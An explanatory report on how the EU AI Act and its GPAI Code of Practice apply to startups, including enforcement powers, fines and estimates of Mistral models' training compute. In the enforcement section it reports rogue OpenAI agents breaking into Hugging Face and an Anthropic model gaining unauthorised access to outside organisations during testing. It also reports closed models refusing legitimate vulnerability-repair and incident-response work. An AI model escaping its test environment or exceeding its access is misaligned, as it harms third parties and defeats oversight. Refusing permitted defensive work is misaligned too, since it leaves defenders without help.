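The experts published a first draft in November 2024. In its response that month, ACT | The App Association (2024), a trade group for app developers, called the Code a valuable step but asked the drafters to avoid unnecessary burdens, particularly on SMEs.

The second draft followed on 19 December, according to the AI news site ActuIA. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 19 commitments for models with systemic risk and included provisional performance indicators. Under its drafting principles, these indicators should reflect each provider's size and capacity. This led to at least two concessions for SMEs. They could concentrate on running existing tests, while larger companies had to try to improve on them. Larger companies also had a target of making 25% of their tests easy for other researchers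 to reuse, while the target for SMEs was zero.

The third draft came out on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the number of systemic-risk commitments to 16 and dropped the performance indicators and, with them, the sentence about the size of systemic-risk providers. It kept a general principle on simplified compliance for SMEs and startups. In its comments on this draft, Hugging Face welcomed a measure on testing models as part of larger systems. The measure took account of SMEs' capacity and gave the AI Office a supporting role.

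The final text reduces the number of commitments to ten, partly by merging earlier ones. It extends the concessions to small mid-cap companies (SMCs) and includes the provisions on governance, shorter reports and help from the AI Office. Article 56(5) of the Act requires performance indicators and reporting commitments to reflect differences in company size. Because the drafters had removed the indicators, this requirement applied only to reporting.

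The loss of the concession on existing tests has a limited effect because the final text does not require large companies to improve on public tests either. A startup can still use an open-source test if it is state-of-the-art, but that standard is high. The second draft defined state-of-the-art tests as those that most AI safety researchers would consider among the best, while the final glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of the field, beyond best practice.

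Under the second draft, companies testing for the most severe risks would also have had to put roughly as much effort into getting the best performance from a model as into their leading research projects. That standard would have varied with a company's budget. The final text keeps the comparison with people who might misuse the model, whose skills do not depend on the provider's size.

### Templates and official help

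A startup can base its framework on METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a free template that anyone can copy and change. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The template follows the structure of the Code and offers sample wording for risk tiers, tests, responsibilities and incidents. One sample tier for cyberattacks begins when a model succeeds half the time at security challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours.

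METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code, that parts are placeholders, and that the sample safeguards may be insufficient for their tiers. METR last updated the template in August 2025, but the Code requires a framework to stay state-of-the-art.

Copying the template too closely could also be expensive. For models that could help non-experts make biological weapons, the template includes a promise to verify that attackers cannot find a general way around the safeguards even after thousands of hours of trying. The Code requires robust safeguards but does not specify this test. A startup that adopts the wording has to run the test, because Commitment 1 requires a company to implement its own framework.

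The Signatory Taskforce gives companies a place to discuss such questions, though it cannot change the text of the Code. Signatories set it up, the AI Office chairs it, and the European Commission says its purpose is the coherent application of the Code. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI* (Werner, 2026) reports that it should help companies prepare for enforcement. A startup could learn there how larger companies interpret a vague measure. But the startup has to send someone to the meetings, and the largest companies can more easily spare staff to influence the discussion.

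The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses the legal meaning of Commitment 8, taking account of proportionality, and compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries. It also gives priorities for implementation and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The checklist should help a startup decide which tasks a founder or board member can take on. However, Commitment 8 already has the most detailed provisions for small companies. A startup probably needs more help with testing and security, where the work is more technical and costs more.

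Support from the AI Office is uncertain. Under Measure 3.5 and Appendix 3.5, small signatories "may contact" the Office, which "may provide support or resources". This gives them no right to money, evaluators or a reply by a deadline. The Office may also have too few staff to help. When the Code came out, the chairs and vice-chairs of its safety chapter wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that the unit's few staff constantly faced urgent deadlines.

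### Whether the drafters wrote it for large laboratories

ACT | The App Association saw some progress in the third draft but complained that SMEs were "still being sidelined in practice". Most app developers will never train a model above 10^25 FLOP, so the complaint applies more to the Code as a whole than to the safety chapter. But the final version of that chapter partly supports the criticism, because its standard governance model assumes board committees, risk executives and internal auditors, and treats small companies as exceptions.

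In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, because the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models. They give models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples.

The statement implies that the drafters would rather keep a startup's model out of the tier than write lighter rules for it, if the model is well behind the frontier. It does not address small companies directly. The drafters wanted the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, and consider measures other than compute. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years.

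This answer is reasonable for the two clearest cases. A startup with a frontier model should face most of the demands that a large laboratory does, and one with a mediocre model should face none of them. But it relies on the Commission to tell them apart. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, and the rebuttal procedure has no deadline. Until the Commission acts, a startup with a mid-range model has to follow a chapter that the drafters did not expect to cover it.

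In the second draft of the Code, the drafters said they might need a more detailed system of tiers, focused on the most dangerous models, if there turned out to be more providers than they had assumed. By March 2025, they thought information from the AI Office confirmed their assumption, and the final text has no such system. The AI Office could propose one when it reviews the Code.

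## How are the rules enforced against a small provider?

Only the European Commission enforces Chapter V, through the AI Office, so a startup deals with one regulator for its model wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model, require changes, take the model off the market and fine the provider. These powers are the same for companies of every size, but the maximum fine would be far harder for a small company to bear. As of early December 2026, the Commission is publicly known to have used only its power to request information.

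### How a case starts

A case can start with a notification, an incident report, a missing document or a tip. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies to report the provider of a model they build on. A startup's own engineers and business customers can therefore report it to the AI Office. A startup that builds on a large provider's model can also use the channel to report that provider for withholding documentation it needs.

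According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and says these may intensify now that it has enforcement powers. It uses those powers if the talks do not settle its concerns. A small company has a lot to gain from the talks, because it can correct a mistake without paying for a legal defence.

### From a request to a recall

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state the purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A lawyer can reply on the startup's behalf, but the startup remains responsible for the content.

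If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a new request and then fine the company for ignoring it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This resembles EU competition law, where a company may decline a "simple request" but must answer a formal decision. Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". The Act does not mention two stages, so a startup should not count on a second request. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that refusing a request can lead to a fine even if the company has broken no other rule.

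Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if it lacks the information to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It first consults the European Artificial Intelligence Board, and it may appoint independent experts. The provider must give access to the model through an API or other technical means, which can include the source code.

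Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to meet its documentation and copyright duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. A provider of a systemic-risk model can also offer commitments. The Commission may make these binding and close the matter. This could be much cheaper for a startup than a dispute, since it can propose a remedy it can afford.

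Cornelißen reports that in September 2026 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". A large laboratory could continue selling its other models, but a startup with one model and €20 million in yearly sales would lose €15 million in sales if it had to stop selling for nine months, as much as the largest fine it could receive.

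The Commission does not have to use its powers in this order. If the documents already prove a breach, it can start proceedings for a fine without testing the model.

### The provider's rights

The procedural rules, set out in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers did (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). They cover access to models, the selection of experts, the opening and closing of proceedings, access to the file, confidential information, and limitation periods, after which the Commission can no longer act.

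The provider normally has at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission requires a measure such as a withdrawal, except in urgent cases. This right comes from the EU's general law on market surveillance, which Article 94 applies to GPAI models. Before a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to comment on preliminary findings, which is tight for a small company that wants to answer with new evidence. The Code considers 20 business days of testing appropriate for most risks. That is about four weeks, so the startup may need to ask for an extension on the day the findings arrive.

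In competition cases, the EU courts let a company refuse to answer questions that would force it to admit an infringement. The same principle should apply here, although no court has ruled on it.

A startup can challenge a fine in the EU courts, and it has a better chance of success than when challenging the rejection of a rebuttal. Article 101 gives the judges unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can set a different amount, including a higher one. Going to court does not automatically postpone payment.

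### A €15 million ceiling for a company with €20 million in sales

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules for GPAI models, failed to answer a request properly, refused access for an evaluation or ignored a required measure.

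The maximum fine is €15 million for every provider with a turnover of up to €500 million, including a startup that has not sold anything yet. Above that turnover, the maximum is 3% of turnover. For a startup with a turnover of €20 million, €15 million is nine months of sales and 25 times the €600,000 that 3% would come to.

Most other fines under the Act follow Article 99, which treats small companies very differently. Under Article 99(6), the ceiling for an SME is the percentage or the fixed amount, whichever is *lower*. The table applies both rules to the same startup:

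| Breach | General ceiling | Ceiling for the startup |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a prohibited AI system, such as one that harmfully manipulates people (Article 99) | 7% or €35 million | €1.4 million |
| Not telling users that they are talking to a chatbot (Article 99) | 3% or €15 million | €600,000 |
| Giving misleading information to a national authority (Article 99) | 1% or €7.5 million | €200,000 |
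| Breaking the rules for GPAI models, or giving the Commission misleading information about one (Article 101) | 3% or €15 million | €15 million |

The startup could therefore receive a fine ten times larger for failing to publish a summary of its training data than for selling a system that the Act bans. There is no obvious good reason for this, though the legislators may have pictured GPAI providers as large companies. The startup cannot rely on the lower ceiling, because Article 99(6) covers only fines "referred to in this Article".

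The Digital Omnibus did not give small GPAI providers a lower ceiling on fines. The Commission's November 2025 proposal kept the lower ceiling for SMEs in Article 99(6) and extended it to small mid-caps, but proposed nothing similar for Article 101, which covers GPAI providers. Wilson Sonsini, writing after the Omnibus was adopted, still gives the higher of the two amounts as the ceiling for these providers.

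### What can reduce a fine

Under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and respect proportionality and appropriateness. It must also consider any commitments the provider made during talks about a systemic risk or under a code of practice. Article 101 does not list the company's size as a factor, whereas Article 99 lists size, turnover and market share, and also requires member states to consider the economic viability of SMEs.

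A startup would have to argue that a large fine is disproportionate to its size, and it would have good arguments. Competition law caps fines at 10% of turnover, which would be €2 million for this company. A fine that bankrupts a provider over a late document would be difficult to defend in court. The EU's data protection law also sets the maximum fine for serious breaches at the higher of €20 million or 4% of turnover, but national authorities routinely fine small businesses a few thousand euros under it.

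So a startup would probably pay much less than €15 million for a first, careless breach. But the fine could exceed €600,000, especially if the company hid a model from the Commission or kept selling one after an order to withdraw it. No GPAI provider has been fined yet, so there are no past fines to compare.

The requirement of intention or negligence protects careful companies. The Commission would struggle to call a missed notification negligent if the startup had kept a calculation that put its model just below the threshold, and the estimate was within the 30% margin. A company that never made an estimate cannot use this defence.

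### The first requests

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that developers of the "most advanced" models were among the recipients, but she did not name them. The safety questions covered three areas:

- how companies protect their models, including the physical infrastructure, against theft by people or by AI
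- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen later told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

The Office separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) also reports that dozens of companies received requests. Virkkunen said the copyright requests went to developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions.

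No startup has been publicly identified as a recipient. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. But a list of more than 30 companies must extend well beyond the few frontier laboratories, so it probably includes some small ones. Mätzler's experience with the requests also suggests this, because his firm acts as the EU representative of foreign providers, and the largest American companies have their own European offices and less need for such a service.

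The copyright requests suggest that the AI Office is more likely to contact a small provider about an Article 53 duty than about dangerous capabilities. Anyone can check online whether a company has published its training summary, as Article 53 requires, so the Office does not need an engineer to do it.

### The dispute over incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has confirmed questioning only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The case concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that Commission officials were already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers began. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped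 steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to be more active.

Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the Commission's demand on 9 October. On the same day, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, model monitoring and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. In November the Commission asked for more information, including where in the EU the incidents had effects and whether new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

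The Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The legal dispute is about whether the Act applies to testing. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the Act's research exclusion covers the incidents because both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

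The text partly supports the Commission, since Article 55 covers risks from a model's development and the exclusion ends once a model is on the market or in service. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If customers were already using it, OpenAI could hardly call the test pre-release research. The lawyers' argument is stronger for a model that nobody outside the company had used.

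If the Commission's reading prevails, a small provider of a systemic-risk model could be fined for an escape during testing, even if the version it later releases is safe. This matters as much to a startup that tests agents as it does to OpenAI, and the startup may have fewer people to build a secure test environment.

### Whom the AI Office can afford to examine

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan. That is about a third of the 100 that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted for the Office's safety unit. The unit can draw on a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and on the scientific panel's 60 experts, though most of them have other jobs.

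In the previous section, testing one model for the four compulsory risks took 160 person-days. If a third of the unit's 36 people spent 220 working days a year only testing models, they could examine roughly 16 models a year. The drafters of the Code expected 5 to 15 companies in the systemic-risk tier, and several of those release more than one model a year, so the leading laboratories alone could use up the unit's capacity.

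The Office will therefore probably reserve evaluations for the most capable models and for companies that have had a serious incident. A startup with a mid-range model just above 10^25 FLOP is unlikely to be a high priority unless a customer or an employee reports it. But the Office may still ask for the startup's documents, because sending a letter takes much less work than running an evaluation, as the copyright requests show.

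The AI Office's limited capacity can also hurt a small provider. The Office decides on rebuttals and advises small signatories, but it also investigates the largest companies, so a startup's request has to compete with those investigations for staff time.

### Signatories and non-signatories

The Commission says in its Guidelines that it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and that it will place more trust in them. It may also treat their commitments under the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. A company that has not signed can expect more questions, but the Commission cannot fine it just for not signing.

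According to Mätzler, the first requests show that the Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. The Office's good-faith promise to signatories ended with the first year.

Signing the Code does not prevent the AI Office from taking enforcement action. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, and they are the two companies now facing possible proceedings. For a startup, the main benefit of signing is that both it and the Office know in advance which documents the Office will ask for.

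## Are Mistral and other European startups covered?

Mistral, a Paris company founded in April 2023, is the only European startup that has probably trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, the research group behind the Commission's cost estimate, lists 33 models it estimates at or above that level. Two are Mistral's, and no other company based in the EU is on the list. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so estimates for later models must start from what their developers have published.

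### Mistral Large and Large 2

Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that Large 2, released that July, took 2.1 × 10^25. It marks both figures "low-precision". For most of the models it marks "high-precision", either the parameter count and dataset size are published or the developer reported the compute directly.

Epoch estimated the training compute of Mistral Large from the known cost of training and the prices of Scaleway, a French cloud company. Dividing the cost by the hourly price of a chip gives the number of chip-hours, which can be converted into FLOP. The result is only 10% above the threshold, so a small error could put the model on the wrong side of it. The estimate falls to 8.8 × 10^24 if the final model took only 80% of the money, and rises to 1.4 × 10^25 if Mistral paid 20% less than Scaleway's price.

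Epoch estimated Large 2's training compute from what it knew about Mistral Large, details of the training cluster and Large 2's benchmark scores. To estimate compute from scores, Epoch fits a curve to models whose compute is known and finds the point on the curve that matches the new model's score. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold. If Epoch overestimated Large 2 by the average factor, the true figure would be 9.5 × 10^24, also below the threshold.

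As a rough check, the architecture-based formula puts Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, above 10^25 FLOP if it was trained on more than 13.6 trillion tokens. Meta used more than 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, released in the same month. Large 2 is therefore probably above the threshold, and *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* lists it with GPT-4o and Grok 4 as a model above the threshold. The evidence is too weak to say whether the first Mistral Large is also above it.

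Neither model has to comply until 2 August 2027, the date Clifford Chance's *Is the AI act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) gives for "legacy" models. The European Commission also lets the provider of such a model omit information from its training summary if it cannot find the information despite its best efforts, or if finding it would be disproportionately hard. The provider must justify the gap in the summary.

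By August 2027, Large 2 will be three years old and far behind the best models. That would make it a good candidate for a rebuttal, because Mistral could compare existing test results instead of forecasting them. Mistral could also stop offering the model before then, although it cannot take back weights people have already downloaded.

### Large 3 and Medium 3.5

Mistral Large 3 does not get the extra time to comply that older models get. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) gives the model's release date as 2 December 2025, four months after the duties began to apply. Mistral trained the model from scratch, so it cannot count as a new version of an older one.

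According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the model has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token, and Mistral trained it on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. From these figures:

- By architecture, the model reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 41 trillion tokens. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* (2025) attributes about 2.5 billion of the active parameters to the part that processes images. Counting only the language part raises the figure to 43 trillion.
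- By hardware, an H200 performs about 10^15 operations per second in a 16-bit format. At 35% utilisation, 3,000 of them need 110 days, or 55 days in an 8-bit format.

Forty-one trillion tokens would be a very large dataset. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models, one of the highest figures any developer has disclosed. A 110-day training run is also long. Large 3 was therefore probably below the threshold after pre-training. But later training and synthetic data also count toward it, and Mistral has published no figure for either.

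The training summary that Article 53 requires would not settle the question. Mistral AI's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for a smaller model, Ministral 3 8B, follows the AI Office's template, which has three size bands for text, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". A provider ticks the same box for 12 trillion tokens as for 45 trillion, but training a model like Large 3 would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP with 12 trillion tokens and 1.1 × 10^25 with 45 trillion.

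Token counts alone can understate Mistral's compute. According to the same summary, Mistral generated synthetic training data with its own models, including Mistral Small 3.1 and Mistral Medium 3. The compute used to generate that data also counts unless the data is public.

Mistral stopped recommending Large 3 for new products on 31 October 2026 and names Large 4 as the replacement, but this does not undo Large 3's earlier release.

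Even less information is available about the Medium series. Stanford CRFM, a Stanford University centre that scores AI developers on openness, gave Mistral no points in its *Mistral Transparency Report* for disclosing the compute, training time or hardware behind Medium 3. ConductAtlas' *EU AI Act General-Purpose AI Classification* quotes a model card that describes the successor, Medium 3.5, as an open-weight model for coding and agents. No estimate of Medium 3.5's compute is public. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, but not the tokens used in training.

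The deadline for Medium 3.5 is uncertain too. Medium 3 came out in May 2025, before the duties applied. If Mistral built Medium 3.5 from the same pre-training run, it could argue that the two models count as one and that it has until August 2027 to comply. If it began a new run, the duties applied from the start.

### Large 4

Mistral Large 4 is the strongest candidate among the models that have to comply today. Mistral opened a public preview on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* lists one trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs. It omits the number of training tokens, the length of the run, the utilisation, the number format and the total compute.

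Under the architecture-based method, the model reaches the threshold after training on 10^25 ÷ (6 × 49 billion), or about 34 trillion, tokens. The hardware-based method uses the chips' peak speed, which for Nvidia's Grace Blackwell is about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in a 16-bit format. Nvidia's data sheets also list a figure twice as high, but it assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros and does not apply to ordinary training. At 35% utilisation, the cluster performs 3.3 × 10^18 operations per second and reaches 10^25 operations in 35 days.

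Nvidia sells these chips in units of two GPUs and one ordinary processor, so if the published figure of 3,800 counted units, Mistral would have had 7,600 GPUs and needed only half the time to train the model. The cluster's power suggests that the figure counts individual GPUs. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, puts the French cluster that trained the model at 10 megawatts (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). A rack of 72 such GPUs draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so 3,800 GPUs need about 7 megawatts, which leaves a reasonable amount for cooling and other equipment, while 7,600 would need almost 14 megawatts.

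Mistral has access to more chips than that. IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3* reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to buy 13,800 GPUs of the same family. These would need around 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, so a 10-megawatt cluster cannot have contained them all.

The table shows how much the pre-training estimate depends on the missing figures:

| Assumption about pre-training | Compute (10^24 FLOP) |
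|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 |
| 25 trillion tokens | 7.4 |
| 34 trillion tokens | 10.0 |
| 40 trillion tokens | 11.8 |
| 30 days at 20% utilisation | 4.9 |
| 60 days at 20% utilisation | 9.8 |
| 60 days at 35% utilisation | 17.2 |
| 90 days at 35% utilisation | 25.9 |

The two methods give somewhat different estimates. A run of two or three months is normal for a flagship model, and at 35% utilisation it would put Large 4 well above the threshold. But 90 days at that rate would mean training on 88 trillion tokens, far more than any developer has disclosed. Probably either utilisation was lower, as is common for mixture-of-experts models, or the run was shorter. A dataset of 20 to 35 trillion tokens seems more likely, which would put training compute between 5.9 × 10^24 and 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP.

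The outcome could then depend on later training. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* describes three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the release of the weights. If the whole cluster had worked on this at 35% utilisation, it would have added 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The actual figure is lower because generating attempts uses chips less efficiently and Mistral was also serving the preview from the same infrastructure. At 10% utilisation, the three weeks would add 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The total must also include the compute used for reinforcement learning before the preview and for generating any synthetic data that is not public.

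Adding the low and high figures for tokens and for those three weeks gives a range of roughly 6 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Large 4 is somewhat more likely to be above the threshold than below it. This estimate rests on public facts and on assumed token counts and utilisation. Mistral can calculate the real figure from its training records.

Mistral also plans to build a new generation of specialised models on Large 4. If Large 4 is in the systemic-risk tier, those models probably are too, since they share its pre-training run. It is unclear whether small versions that Mistral makes by distillation would also be in the tier.

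| Model | Released | Training compute | Position | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Epoch AI) | Too close to call | 2 August 2027 |
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Epoch AI) | Probably above | 2 August 2027 |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Passes 10^25 at about 41 trillion tokens | Probably below | Release |
| Medium 3.5 | 2026 | No public estimate | Unknown | Release, unless it shares Medium 3's pre-training run |
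| Large 4 | October 2026 | About 6 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25 (estimate) | Probably above | Release |

### What Mistral has disclosed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that Mistral was among the first 26 companies to sign the Code of Practice. The European Commission lists Mistral as a signatory of the whole Code, so the company has committed to the Safety and Security chapter.

Mistral has published training summaries for several models. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries from A+ to F on transparency and on usefulness. The summaries for Large 3, Small 4 and the three Ministral 3 models each received a C on both. AIAL could not find summaries for two coding models, Devstral 2 and Devstral Small, and believes both need one. Large 4 and Medium 3.5 do not appear in any of AIAL's lists, which could mean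 that no summary exists or that AIAL has not looked at them yet.

The documents give little detail. The summary for Ministral 3 8B names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source but describes the other public datasets only by type. Where the template asks for the names of the company's web crawlers, Mistral answered "NA". AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) calls this a clear omission, because website owners cannot block a crawler whose name they do not know. The researchers also had trouble finding Mistral's summaries, but they preferred its separate summary for each model to Google's single document for a whole model family.

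Mistral seems to have prepared for the start of enforcement. AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026) dates the latest version of the summary for the 3B model to 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission's powers began. The summary for the 8B model is dated 31 July 2025, presumably by mistake, since it gives a release date in December 2025.

The public record is much thinner on systemic risk:

| Item | Public record for Mistral |
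|---|---|
| Signature of the Code | Yes, all three chapters |
| Training summaries | Yes for Large 3, Small 4 and Ministral 3; none listed for Medium 3.5 or Large 4 |
| Total training compute | No figure for Large 3 or Large 4 |
| Notification to the Commission | None public |
| Safety and Security Framework | None confirmed |
| Model Report | None confirmed |
| Statement on whether a model has systemic risk | None confirmed |

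These gaps do not show that Mistral has broken the rules, because the rules do not require anyone to publish notifications or full frameworks and Model Reports. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* refers customers to an "AI Governance Hub" for technical documentation, but providing customers with documentation is an ordinary Article 53 duty and does not indicate a model's tier.

If Large 4 is above the threshold, the Code's deadlines are probably counted from 6 October, when the public preview opened through an API, rather than 29 October, when Mistral uploaded the weights. Mistral would then have had to approve its framework by 22 September and send the AI Office a Model Report by 6 October. If the Office accepted an interim report, the full one would have been due by 27 October.

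Mistral says that cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested Large 4 between the preview and the release of the weights. They used a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". This is similar to the Code's requirement that independent evaluators get access to a less restricted model. It is not publicly known whether the tests met the Code's standards.

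### Open weights and hacking ability

Classification matters more for Mistral because it publishes its models' weights. IntuitionLabs reports that Large 3 has an Apache 2.0 licence, so it can qualify for the open-source exemption if it is below the threshold. Large 4 cannot qualify if it is above the threshold. Medium 3.5 has a "Modified MIT" licence. If the modification restricts who may use the model, the release may not count as open-source under the Act, even if the model is below the threshold.

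Large 4 is also reportedly strong at cybersecurity, which is relevant to one of the Code's four compulsory risks, large-scale cyberattacks. At the preview, Mistral AI called it one of the world's strongest models for cybersecurity. It solved 93% of the 40 exercises in Cybench, a set drawn from security competitions. It also scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and then repairing a real flaw in open-source software.

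Mistral explains that leading closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored near zero on that last test because they refused the task. The result therefore shows that Large 4 can and will do the task, but not that it is more capable than those models. Its lead among open models is also doubtful. Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model on cybersecurity, but in the results Mistral published with the weights, it scores 51% on an index of finding, reproducing and repairing flaws, behind DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%.

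These results matter even if the true compute is below 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can designate a smaller model under Annex XIII. Large 4 has several of the features listed there: a trillion parameters, strong benchmark results, and the ability to use tools and work through long tasks. It is harder to tell whether it reaches the threshold of 10,000 business users, because companies can download the weights and run them on their own computers without registering with Mistral.

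If the model is above the threshold, Mistral could try to rebut the presumption. Mistral's own results give some support to Quinn Emanuel's first argument, that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, Large 4 scores 41% and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9%. In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Large 4 to Claude Opus 5.5 only 22% of the time. A gap of this size in general ability would be a reasonable start to a rebuttal.

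Mistral's marketing makes that argument harder to defend. The Commission could cite the launch announcement, which has a section headed "Frontier performance" and claims that the model surpasses closed frontier models at locating objects in images. It could also argue that near-frontier hacking ability is enough to keep the model in the tier, even if it trails in other areas. Mistral would have to answer that the closed models scored low because they refused tasks, and would otherwise have done better. It could also argue that Large 4 adds less danger if people can already download stronger Chinese models, although only the most advanced models count in the legal test.

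The second argument, that a capable model presents no systemic risk, looks even weaker. In Mistral's tests, Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, up from about 95% for the preview, but refusals do not count as grounds for a rebuttal.

Releasing such a model can help defenders. Mistral argues that they often have to prove a flaw exists before they can repair it, and that closed models block this work. Nolan reports that after the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, and then switched to an open Chinese model. That benefit can count when assessing whether the model's risks are acceptable, but it does not take the model out of the tier.

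### Is Mistral still a small company?

Wikipedia's *Mistral AI* lists 350 employees for 2025. That is too many for an SME but well under the 750-employee limit for a small mid-cap (SMC), although the company has probably grown since it began building its own data centres.

Mistral's balance sheet almost certainly exceeds the €129 million limit for an SMC, since the loan for chips alone is several times that amount. Mistral therefore qualifies only if its turnover is €150 million or less. Even if its turnover is higher, it could still count as an SMC for a while. Under the EU's definition of an SME, on which the SMC class is modelled, a company normally changes class only after it has been over a limit for two years in a row.

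The answer affects paperwork more than substance, because SMC status would mainly bring Mistral simpler governance and a shorter Model Report under the Code.

### Other European developers

No other European startup is publicly known to have trained a model near the threshold. Some are so far below it that missing data hardly matters, but for others there is too little information to be sure.

Pleias, a French company that trains small language models on openly licensed data, is far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A model with 3 billion parameters would need more than 550 trillion training tokens to reach it. Other small European models that AIAL lists are also far below it. The Polish Bielik v3 11B, for example, would need about 150 trillion tokens. Pleias also shows that a small company can handle the ordinary duties well, since its training summaries have the best grades on AIAL's list,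 ahead of those of every large laboratory.

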